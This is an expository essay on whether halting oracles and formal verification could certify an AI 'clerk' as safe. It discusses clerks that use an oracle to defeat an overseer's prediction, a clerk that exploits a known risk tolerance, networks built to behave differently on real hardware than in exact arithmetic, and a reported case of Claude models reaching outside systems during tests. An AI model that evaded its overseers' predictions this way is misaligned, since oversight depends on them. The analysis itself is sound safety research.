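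To see why, start with a procedure that queries the oracle. The guesser for time t runs this procedure for at most t steps, with a stand-in for the oracle. For each query about whether a program stops, the stand-in simulates that program for t steps and returns "yes" only if it has stopped by then. If the procedure does not finish in time, the guess is "no". With the real oracle, the procedure makes only finitely many queries before it finishes. Once t is large enough for that run to finish, and for every queried program that ever stops to have stopped, the stand-in gives the same answers as the oracle, so the guess is right from then on.

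Conversely, suppose a family has a guesser. An inspector with the oracle asks whether the guess will change after time 1, then whether it will change after time 2, and so on. Each question is a halting query about a program that runs the guesser and stops if the guess changes after the given time. Eventually the oracle answers "no", and the guess at that time is correct.

An ordinary program can thus eventually settle on all the same answers as a halting oracle, but in general it cannot recognise when it has changed a guess for the last time. If a program could do so, it would solve the halting problem by waiting for that change and reporting the guess. An office that must decide on Friday whether to switch a clerk on therefore has to use Friday's guess, which may later change.

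Some questions need more changes of guess than others. Farhat and Didehvar (2026), in *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?*, explain how to convert these changes into oracle queries. If a guess can change at most twice, the inspector writes one program that stops at the first change and another that stops at the second. The oracle's answers about these two programs show whether to keep or reverse the initial guess. This method works for any limit that a program can calculate in advance. But for some families that the oracle can decide, no program can calculate such a limit, and the inspector must choose each query based on the earlier answers.

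Farhat and Didehvar also describe a way to find out whether a program stops by tossing coins. Each run of the method begins with two coin tosses. If both land tails, it reports "it never stops". Otherwise it runs the program and reports "it stops" if the program does. When the program never stops, the only possible report is "it never stops". When the program does stop, three quarters of the reports are "it stops". The majority of reports is therefore always correct. Farhat and Didehvar prove that methods of this kind, in which the correct report need only be the more probable one, can decide exactly what a halting oracle can decide. The difficulty is that some runs may not have finished, so even if every report so far is "it never stops", most of the eventual reports may be "it stops".

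### Two questions beyond the oracle

The limit lemma gives a short proof that even a halting oracle cannot always decide whether a clerk deletes only finitely many files. The proof uses another program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts.

1. Suppose that some procedure with a halting oracle decides, for every program and input, whether the program deletes only finitely many files. By the limit lemma there is a guesser G for this question, and G is an ordinary program.
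2. Write a clerk that contains G and works in endless rounds. Its input is the text of some program p. In round t, the clerk uses G to make the guess for time t about the question "Does p delete only finitely many files when its input is its own text?"
3. If the guess is "yes", the clerk deletes a file in that round, creating a blank one first if none is left. If the guess is "no", it deletes nothing and goes on to the next round.
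4. Give the clerk its own text. If the guesses settle on "yes", the clerk deletes a file in every round from some point on, so it deletes infinitely many. If they settle on "no", it stops deleting files at some point, so it deletes only finitely many. The final guess is wrong either way.

No such guesser exists, and so no such procedure exists. The clerk in this proof never consults the oracle, because G only imitates it.

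The oracle therefore cannot always decide whether a clerk answers every request. Given any program that runs for ever and may delete files, we can write a clerk that, on request number n, simulates the program until it has deleted n files and then replies. This clerk answers every request if and only if the program deletes infinitely many files. So anyone who could decide whether clerks answer every request could also decide whether programs delete only finitely many files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* likewise uses the problem of whether a program gives an output for every input as an example of a problem harder than the halting problem.

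The oracle does let the inspector confirm one of the two possible answers to each question. To look for a request that the clerk fails to answer, the inspector asks "Does the clerk answer request 1?", then asks about request 2, and so on. If there is such a request, the oracle eventually answers "no" and the inspector can reject the clerk, but otherwise the inspector goes on asking for ever. To confirm that a clerk deletes only finitely many files, the inspector asks whether it deletes anything after step 1, after step 2, and so on, and a single "no" is enough. If the clerk never stops deleting files, the inspector again goes on asking for ever.

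The inspector cannot ask the oracle whether their own series of queries will end. A program that carries out the series has to consult the oracle, and a halting oracle is only defined for ordinary programs, which do not consult one.

### Post's theorem and the ranking of safety questions

*Post's theorem* connects the levels of the hierarchy with what oracles can do. An ordinary program can confirm every true "yes" in a family of questions if and only if the family is Σ₁, and every true "no" if and only if it is Π₁. A program with a halting oracle, which answers Σ₁ questions, can confirm every "yes" exactly when the family is Σ₂ and every "no" exactly when it is Π₂. It can decide the family exactly when the family is both Σ₂ and Π₂, because it can search for confirmation of "yes" and of "no" at the same time until it finds one. An oracle for Σ₂ questions raises these levels by one, and the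 hierarchy has no highest level.

Whether a clerk answers every request is among the hardest Π₂ questions, or Π₂-complete in Kim's terms. A Π₂ question has the form "for every x, is there a y that passes some check?" For any such question, we can write a clerk that takes x as its request, searches for a suitable y, and replies when it finds one. This clerk answers every request exactly when the answer to the Π₂ question is "yes". Π₂-completeness also explains why Pérez-Acle found that no ordinary program can confirm all the clerks that obey the rule, or all those that break it. A family that allowed either kind of confirmation would be Σ₁ or Π₁, and a halting oracle could decide it. Turing's oracle of 1939, which answers Π₂ questions, would directly settle whether a clerk answers every request.

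Program equivalence is another problem of this rank. Before an office replaces an old AI clerk, it may want to know whether the new one will always give the same replies. The two are equivalent if, for every request and every step at which either replies, there is a step at which the other gives the same reply. A halting oracle can't decide this in general. To see why, take any clerk and write a version that sends "received" whenever the original would reply, and otherwise sends nothing. This version is equivalent to a clerk that immediately sends "received" to everyone exactly if the original answers every request, and a halting oracle can't always decide whether it does.

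The difficulty here is that a clerk might never answer a request. If the office already knows that both clerks answer every request, the inspector needs only one halting query, about a program that runs both clerks on each request in turn and stops if their replies ever differ.

A designer may ask an even harder question, whether any program of a given kind meets a specification. Kim calls this problem *program synthesis*. It has three alternating clauses: there exists a program such that, for every input, there exists a step at which the program finishes with an acceptable output. Kim proves that the problem is Σ₃-complete for a simple programming language with loops. A halting oracle can therefore neither confirm every "yes" nor confirm every "no".

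| Question | Form | Level | With a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the clerk delete a file on this request? | there exists | Σ₁ | one query decides it |
| Will it delete a file on any request? | there exists | Σ₁ | one query decides it |
| Will it never delete a file? | for every | Π₁ | one query decides it |
| Will it delete only finitely many files? | there exists, for every | Σ₂ | a search confirms every "yes" |
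| Will it answer every request? | for every, there exists | Π₂ | a search confirms every "no" |
| Will it always give the same replies as the old clerk? | for every, there exists | Π₂ | a search confirms every "no" |
| Does any clerk of this kind answer every request acceptably? | there exists, for every, there exists | Σ₃ | no general way to confirm either answer |

The ranking depends on what people mean by safety. Kang and Kim put safety at Π₁ in the title of their paper, whereas Kim's paper on synthesis describes standard safety verification as Π₂-complete. For Kang and Kim, a program is safe if it never does anything forbidden, so a clerk that does nothing is safe. Standard verification also requires the program to finish its work on every input. A halting oracle could therefore certify that a clerk is harmless, but not always that it will also finish its work.

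### Replacing "eventually" with a number

The questions that the oracle cannot decide all involve a requirement with no limit, such as that the clerk must *eventually* reply or that its deletions must *eventually* end. If the office sets a limit, the oracle can often decide the question.

One rule might require the clerk to reply to every request of n symbols within n² steps. A program can check any single request by simulating n² steps, so the rule has only a "for every" clause and is Π₁. The inspector writes a program that goes through all the requests and stops if the clerk misses a deadline. The clerk follows the rule exactly when this program never stops, which a halting oracle can decide with one query. An ordinary checker still cannot decide every rule with a deadline. If the deadline is removed, even the halting oracle cannot always settle whether the clerk follows the rule.

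The same method works for deletions. Checking whether the clerk deletes at most ten files takes one query, about a program that simulates the clerk and halts at the eleventh deletion. Checking whether the clerk deletes nothing after its first million steps also takes one query. If the inspector doesn't know what limit to choose, they can ask the oracle whether the clerk deletes more than ten files, more than twenty, more than forty, and so on until the answer is "no". This finds a limit for every clerk that eventually stops deleting files. If the clerk never stops, every answer is "yes" and the inspector must decide when to give up.

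Kim finds a similar drop in program synthesis. If the program only has to be right on a finite list of examples, the question of whether a suitable program exists falls from Σ₃ to Σ₁, and a halting oracle can decide it. But the program may then do anything on inputs outside the list. A deadline gives up less, because it still covers every request, and few offices would want a clerk whose replies might come too late to be useful.

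## What changes when the overseen AI can consult the same oracle?

An overseer with a halting oracle can predict what any AI program without access to the oracle will do, because the program cannot find out what the oracle will answer. If the program can query the same oracle, it can again do the opposite of what the overseer predicts.

### Clerks that query the oracle

An *oracle program* is a program that can, at any step, ask the halting oracle whether some ordinary program stops. No oracle program can decide, for every oracle program, whether that program will ever delete a file. The proof is the same as for ordinary programs, except that the programs in it can also query the oracle.

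1. Suppose that an oracle program C decides this question, always in finite time.
2. Write a clerk that contains C. The clerk can run C in full, because it can make every query that C needs.
3. The clerk receives the text of a program and uses C to find out whether that program deletes a file when given its own text. If the answer is "yes", the clerk sends a harmless reply. If the answer is "no", it deletes a file.
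4. When the clerk receives its own text, C's answer about it is wrong.

The argument works whatever questions the oracle answers. Turing gave a version of it in 1939 for his own, stronger oracle. Suppose an o-machine (a machine that can consult this oracle) could recognise which o-machines print digits for ever. Another o-machine could then go through those machines in order and print the opposite of the first machine's first digit, the second machine's second digit, and so on, swapping 0 and 1. This machine also prints for ever, so it has a place in the order, say the 50th. Its 50th digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no o-machine can recognise which o-machines print for ever.

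A second-level oracle, which decides whether a given program that queries the halting oracle will stop, can settle these questions. It decides every Σ₂ question, including whether an ordinary clerk deletes only finitely many files. An inspector can also use it to find out whether a planned series of queries to the halting oracle will ever end. But deciding whether programs that query the second-level oracle stop takes a third-level oracle, and the same problem recurs at every level. Computability theorists call each step up a *Turing jump*. There is no top level, and even an oracle that combined all the numbered levels could not decide halting for the programs that query it.

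An oracle's verdicts are guaranteed to be correct only for programs that can't consult that oracle or one at least as strong. To judge every AI that has a halting oracle, an overseer needs an oracle one level higher and must keep those AIs from consulting it.

### Rationing the clerk's queries

An inspector with the same oracle can still predict some of these clerks, such as one that may make at most ten queries on each request. The inspector asks the oracle whether the clerk will ever reach its first query. If it will, the inspector simulates the clerk up to that point, puts the clerk's question to the oracle, and feeds the answer into the simulation. The inspector repeats this for each later query. Once the clerk will make no more queries, the rest of the run is an ordinary computation, and the inspector can use one halting query to find out whether it includes a deletion. The inspector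 needs up to 21 queries, so a clerk limited to ten cannot use this method to predict its own action and then do the opposite.

The ration helps only with one request at a time. For any ordinary program that may delete files, we can write a second program, a clerk. On request number n, the clerk queries the oracle once to find out whether the first program deletes anything after step n, and deletes a file if the answer is no. The clerk therefore deletes a file on some request if and only if the first program deletes only finitely many files, and a halting oracle cannot always decide whether it does.

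### An agent that defies proofs

A designer may have an innocent reason to make a program defy predictions. The forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives an example based on updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice. The agent has access to its own source code and uses the oracle to find out what a fixed formal system can prove, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Otherwise, the agent looks for proofs of what each action would be worth and chooses the best.

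The defiant rule protects the agent from worthless proofs. A false premise implies anything, so if the system could prove that the agent won't take an action, it could also prove that taking that action would be disastrous. The agent might then reject a good action. If the system proves only true statements, the rule ensures that it can't prove the agent won't take a given available action.

If deleting a file is one of those actions, an inspector who relies on that system can never certify that the agent won't do it. The post does prove what the agent will choose in one example, but the proof assumes that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself.

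### Announcing a verdict

A clerk can also learn a verdict without querying the oracle if somebody announces it. Suppose the office posts the verdict on a notice, which the clerk reads before it starts work. The clerk sends a reply if the notice reads "will delete" and deletes a file if it reads "will not delete", so whichever verdict the office posts will be false.

The notice is part of the clerk's input, so there is a separate question for each notice, and the oracle answers both correctly. But neither notice would come true. If the office keeps the verdict private and leaves the notice blank, the clerk does one definite thing, which the oracle can predict.

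Another clerk might do whatever the notice predicts. Either notice would then come true, so the office's choice would determine whether the file survives. Before announcing anything, the inspector should therefore ask the oracle how the clerk would respond to each possible notice. The oracle can answer because a clerk that only reads notices is still an ordinary program.

A clerk might also infer its verdict. If the office runs only clerks that the oracle has cleared, any running clerk can conclude that its verdict was "will not delete". But it cannot use this to prove the oracle wrong. A program that deletes a file on reaching this conclusion would delete a file when run, so the oracle would not have cleared it.

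### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argue that a similar problem arises without any halting oracle. They accept that the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues leaves room for a predictor designed for one particular AI system. They then try to rule out such a predictor for any highly intelligent system, if it must establish with certainty that the system's actions will have acceptable results. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

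1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety predictor exists for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects how likely it is to do harm.
3. Therefore no such safety predictor exists.

The argument that the system could use the predictor assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it judges.

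The premise about deliberation rests on intuition, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. To deliberate is to weigh reasons, and they think nobody can know how the reasons will balance without weighing them. This is plausible if the prediction has to give the exact result, but predicting safety requires much less. Suppose a clerk deliberates for hours over each reply, and a filter then removes every delete command from its output. The clerk doesn't know in advance what it will write, but it can read its own code and be certain that it will not delete a file. One could answer that the argument doesn't apply to this clerk because its deliberation has no effect on deletion. But then the argument doesn't rule out building and certifying intelligent systems of this kind.

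A system also probably can't use every predictor that applies to it. An ordinary clerk can't use a halting oracle, and a clerk that must reply within a second can't run a predictor that takes an hour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider designing an AI that cannot run its predictor or cannot see its own source code. They call this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to make a flexible learner incapable of learning something relatively simple. That worry is reasonable for a short, fast predictor, but less so for one that needs more computing time than the system has.

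### Must a safety predictor be simpler than the system?

A predictor could be simpler than the system it predicts by having a shorter program or needing less computation. Its program can be shorter, since Turing's universal machine has a fixed table of instructions and can reproduce the behaviour of programs far longer than that table. But simulation doesn't reduce the computation, because a system that simulated itself would have to go through its whole deliberation inside the simulation before it learned the result.

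A predictor may also need far more computation than the system it predicts. An inspector can spend a month examining a clerk that answers in a second. For example, checking everything a clerk could do in its first thousand steps is slow but takes no intelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the existence of "stupid but complex" predictors "purely stipulative". Yet in defending the premise about deliberation, they describe a predictor more complex than the system it predicts. They grant that an observer who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but say the prediction would take much more computation than the choice.

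So a safety predictor need not be simpler than the system. In practice, however, exhaustive checks soon take too long, and if a faster predictor had to be intelligent, it would need its own safety predictor.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't cover merely probable predictions. People often predict their own behavior with some confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 against such predictions. On their reading, anything that controls a system must have the same structure as the system, so a controller for an AI would be about as complex as the AI and would need predicting just as much. This reading is too strong. A guard can prevent all deletions by blocking every delete command, without any model of the clerk.

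One part of the argument holds. If a system can finish running its predictor before it acts, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, no definite prediction can be right, although a prediction given as a probability still can be.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult it. They were looking for a foundation for game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other. Then no pair of choices is stable, because the player who is about to lose would switch. A halting oracle doesn't help, because each player would have to predict a program that also consults the oracle. The usual solution in game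 theory is for both players to choose at random, and Fallenstein and colleagues let the oracle answer at random too.

A query to a *reflective oracle* has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If M always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
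- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a "yes".

An output of 1 means that the clerk deletes a file, and 0 means that it replies. A contrary clerk can contain its own text and ask the oracle, "Is the probability that I delete a file greater than 1/2?" It deletes a file if the answer is "no" and replies if the answer is "yes". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, the clerk deletes a file with probability 1 − x.

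If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, so x would be 1 and the clerk would never delete a file, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, so x would be 0 and the clerk would always delete a file, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − x is exactly 1/2. The oracle answers "yes" and the clerk deletes a file half the time each, and the answers obey the rules.

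An inspector can estimate this probability as precisely as they like. The oracle will answer "yes" if asked whether the probability is greater than 0.4 and "no" if asked whether it is greater than 0.6, and further queries can narrow the range. But the inspector cannot find out on Thursday whether the clerk will delete a file on Friday. That depends on the answer the clerk receives on Friday, which is independent of any answer the inspector receives.

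A clerk can also exploit a known tolerance. Suppose the office accepts a 1% chance of deletion. A clerk might ask the oracle whether its own chance of deleting a file is greater than 1%, and delete one only if the answer is "no". By the same reasoning, it deletes a file exactly 1% of the time.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle of this kind amounts to a list of probabilities, one for each query. The list affects how programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers obey the rules. For the contrary clerk, only x matters. If x is below 1/2, the clerk deletes a file more than half the time, so the rules correct x to 1. If x is above 1/2, they correct it to 0. If x is exactly 1/2, they allow any value from 0 to 1, so x can stay at 1/2. A value that the rules allow to stay unchanged is called a *fixed point*. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold,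 there would be no fixed point.

A complete oracle needs a fixed point for all queries at once, including queries about programs that ask about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. One of the theorem's conditions is that any mixture of two allowed corrections is also allowed. This condition holds because the oracle may answer with any probability at the threshold.

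There can be more than one fixed point. Consider an obedient clerk that asks whether it is more likely than not to delete a file, deletes it if the answer is "yes", and replies if the answer is "no". The oracle may always answer "yes", always answer "no", or answer "yes" half the time, and all three obey the rules. Whether the clerk deletes the file therefore depends on which oracle it consults. The same happens in games with several *Nash equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

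### What the oracle gives up

A reflective oracle gives up definite answers at the threshold and truthful reports of whether a program will finish. For programs that may run for ever, Fallenstein and colleagues require the oracle to answer "yes" if the probability of output 1 is greater than p, and "no" if the probability of output 0 is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer. A clerk that searches for ever neither deletes a file nor replies, so both probabilities are zero, and the oracle may report that the clerk is certain to delete a file.

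However, the oracle can err in only one direction. It must answer "yes" if the true probability of deletion is greater than the tolerance p, so an inspector who approves clerks only after a "no" will never approve one that exceeds p. The inspector may still reject harmless clerks that sometimes run for ever. The tolerance can be tiny but must be above zero, because if p is 0, even a clerk that always replies is exactly at the threshold, and the oracle may answer "yes".

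### Approximating the oracle

Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to find a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers.

Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k it assigns a probability to each of the first k queries, choosing from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check that the answers don't yet break a rule. The next stage adds a query and refines the earlier probabilities. If no refinement passes the check, the program backtracks and tries other values. Each stage has only finitely many options, and since a reflective oracle exists, some path through the stages never fails. The program therefore returns to each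 stage only finitely often, and its guesses converge on a reflective oracle. As with the limit lemma, nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is.

A halting oracle could therefore also calculate this reflective oracle's answers to any precision. Leike and colleagues use this to show that no single method can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, a program might use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite. The program would use no random answers, so its behaviour would be certain, and the oracle would have to predict it with certainty but would be wrong.

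The "grain of truth" problem in their title concerns players who learn one another's strategies from experience. A player can learn only strategies that its initial beliefs gave some probability. But the other players choose best responses to their own beliefs, and a best response to a class of strategies usually lies outside that class. The strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle avoid this problem because they include both everything that ordinary programs can compute and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class.

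*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. It proves that in a repeated game with known rules and unknown opponents, players with such beliefs eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. For players who don't know the rules, or even that they have opponents, the result requires *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Over time, it becomes almost certain that each player's strategy is close to the best response. An ordinary program can approximate these strategies too.

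Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It predicts its future actions instead of planning them, and chooses its next action based on that prediction. Its beliefs about itself are consistent, so an idealised agent can predict its own choices as long as the predictions are probabilities. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply reflective oracles to several agents that predict themselves and one another. They note that AI systems built from the same base model are likely to behave alike, so what an agent knows about itself is evidence about the others.

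These results assume that everyone consults the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, and it is just as hard to justify for an inspector. If the inspector and the obedient clerk consult different reflective oracles, the inspector's oracle may report that the clerk never deletes a file, while the clerk's oracle answers "yes" and the clerk deletes a file every time.

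## Is a correct answer about behaviour enough to call a program safe?

A halting oracle answers a mathematical question about a piece of text. Suppose an engineer uses one to find out whether a clerk program will ever delete a file, and the answer is no. The answer holds only for the program in the text, in the surroundings the text describes, and under the text's definition of "delete". Whether the real clerk program is safe also depends on how well the text matches the program and the office where it runs.

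### Three inputs

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list what a typical formal verification starts from: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. Someone who asks a halting oracle about safety has to supply the same three things:

- **The whole overseen program.** For a clerk built on a language model, this includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), the rule for choosing each next word at random, the tools the clerk can use, and the memory it keeps between requests.
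- **A model of its environment.** This covers the files, the other programs in the office, and the people who send requests and read replies.
- **A specification of harm**, precise enough for a program to apply.

The environment has hardly mattered so far, because the clerk itself gave the delete command. But a clerk with no delete command can still send a reply that causes another program to delete a file. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a model of the world, we can only verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, although we often care about the outcomes.

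### Harm as a check on a joint history

Suppose the environment starts in state s₀. At step t the clerk takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ, part of which the clerk can observe. The joint history of the clerk and its environment up to step t is

hₜ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₜ, sₜ)

Harm is then a check that takes hₜ and returns "yes" or "no" in finite time. "Will the clerk ever cause harm?" becomes "Is there a step t at which Harm(hₜ) is 'yes'?" This is a Σ₁ question, so one query answers it, provided the program in the query simulates both the clerk and the environment.

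The model can allow several responses at each step instead of predicting a single future, and the program can then search through all of them. If the model gives each response a probability that a program can calculate exactly, one query settles whether the chance of harm is greater than, say, 1%. The program works out the chance of harm by step 1, by step 2 and so on. This chance can never fall, and the program stops if it exceeds 1%.

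### A program with parts missing

Suppose the clerk keeps notes on past requests and reads them before handling a new one. The inspector submits the weights, the sampling rule and the tools, but forgets the notes. The oracle correctly answers that the submitted program never deletes a file. In the office, the notes include an old message that reads "clear out the archive on Fridays", and on Friday the clerk deletes the archived files.

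Even a complete list of parts may describe the wrong program, because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using the common "single precision" format gets 0 because the format has no room for the extra 1. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which can vary from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be right about a neural network in exact arithmetic and wrong about the same network on a real machine. They also show that someone can design a network to behave completely differently on a real machine than it does in exact arithmetic. A halting oracle could deal with this if the inspector described the machine's rounding and every order in which it might add. Szász and colleagues expect such checks to be much harder to compute, but an oracle isn't limited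 by how hard a check is to compute.

The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, describes a correct proof that covered too little. AI agents had written a compression library and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. Another AI agent then tested the library more than 105 million times. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside the proof. One was in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every such proof assumes to be correct. The other was in the part of the library that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification.

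### A wrong model of the environment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An oracle given that simulation as its model of the environment could have correctly answered that Claude would never reach an outside system.

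One precaution is to use a model that includes more than can really happen. If the clerk does no harm under any response in the model, and the model includes everything the office might do, then the clerk will do no harm in the real office. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a self-driving car in city traffic, such a permissive model would produce too many false alarms to be useful, and that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. A permissive model of the office would also produce false alarms. If it allows a colleague to react to any reply by wiping the disk, every clerk that replies would count as dangerous.

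Another approach is to estimate how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for a run of 1,000 steps but only 37% for a run of 10,000. The bound falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so the formula gives no support to an oracle's verdict about a clerk that runs for ever.

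Missing facts about the world limit how good the model can be. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. One commenter replied that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life. Even if that is right, the laws alone are not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour formal guarantees, note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. An oracle could handle a simulation of any size, but someone would still have to measure the cells to supply those facts.

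Some of the facts that determine whether a program is safe may not exist yet. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone now knows, but a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar interaction, and the same help could then be dangerous.

### A rule that misses the harm

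Suppose the specification is that the clerk must never issue a delete command. The oracle is right that the clerk never will, but the clerk still destroys a contract by overwriting it with blank pages.

A better rule would require every file to keep its contents unless its owner changes it. Seshia and colleagues recommend this kind of rule, which covers the behaviour of the whole system. It is hard to define what it means for part of a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian, but fairly easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object.

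"Harm" in general is much harder to define, and a record of what happened may not be enough to identify it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it. They make up 10% of its patients. Another 10% die from the treatment but would have died of the disease anyway, and their records could be identical to those of the first group. To tell the two groups apart, the harm check needs the model of the environment as well as the history, so it can work out what would have happened without the treatment.

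Formal definitions of harm also disagree. Suppose the clerk deletes a file that an automatic clean-up would have deleted a minute later. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, the clerk has done none. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead defines harm partly by whether the action actually caused the bad outcome, so it can count the deletion as harm. Its definition also needs a "default utility", a normal level of well-being for the situation. A clerk that fails to send someone an unexpected bonus then does no harm, even though the person could have been better off. Dalrymple and colleagues start from a similar definition. But somebody has to choose the default, and a halting oracle can't help with that.

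Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that every specification of harm is incomplete. That is plausible, but an incomplete specification isn't always unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A rule that leaves out financial fraud may be good enough for a program that can only sort photographs. Großmann also accepts that people can specify narrow tasks, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions.

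In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that a proof based on a world model and a safety specification doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right. Writing down the assumptions lets other people check them for mistakes, but a proof that starts from them can't show that they are true.

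### Why imagine unlimited computation?

It can be useful to ask what a halting oracle would leave unsolved, even though nobody can build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* defends this kind of question with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the work consisted of. The essay argues that if we can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the problem itself.

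johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, uses the same idea to decide what to work on. Someone planning a long drive doesn't begin with petrol stations, because they are everywhere. Computing power and data are becoming cheap in the same way, so the problems that deserve attention are those that would remain if both were free. For the office, the exercise leaves the three inputs. Even with a halting oracle, the inspector would still have to describe the clerk and the office accurately and decide what counts as harm.

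*Unbounded analysis* concedes several weaknesses in the method. Nobody can run the imaginary program, so mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed. A theorist may also make an assumption that removes the difficult part of the problem. For example, the theorist could assume that an AI checks its successor by simulating it exactly, but this requires the successor to be smaller than the AI, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable. Or the theorist may use a symbol for the difficult part without explaining it. "Harm" could be such a symbol in the harming problem, where Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a precise definition exists.

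In a comment on johnswentworth's post, John Maxwell raised a different objection, that some failures may occur only in the idealised algorithm and never in a real one. The reply was that a designer can use unlimited computation but doesn't have to, so any solution that works without it still works with it, and removing the limit can never make a problem harder. This is true if only the overseer gets the extra power, but not if the clerk can consult the halting oracle too.

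Shannon's chess search is finite, and faster machines and better shortcuts made good computer chess possible, but no amount of extra time or memory turns a computer into a halting oracle. So a problem that remains even with the oracle is a real one, but a problem that the oracle removes may still be impossible for any actual machine to solve.

### Asking for a program instead of checking one

An office could also use the oracle to find a program that meets a specification. In the simplest case, the specification is a finite list of tests. The inspector goes through all programs in order of length and asks the oracle whether each one stops on every test. If the program does, the inspector runs it and compares its outputs with the right ones. The first program to pass is the shortest one that meets the specification. An ordinary computer could also find a program that passes by running many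 side by side, but it couldn't always tell whether that program was the shortest, because a shorter one might still be running.

The shortest program may not be the one the office wants. Suppose files 2, 4, 6 and 9 are protected, and the office needs a program that takes a file number n and returns 1 if the clerk may delete file n and 0 otherwise. The office tests only files 1 to 6, for which the correct outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Programs are formulas made from n, single digits, brackets and the signs +, −, ×, % and ≠. Here a % b is the remainder when a is divided by b, and a ≠ b is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.

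One correct program is

(n≠2)×(n≠4)×(n≠6)×(n≠9)

which is 23 characters long. But the search stops at

n%2

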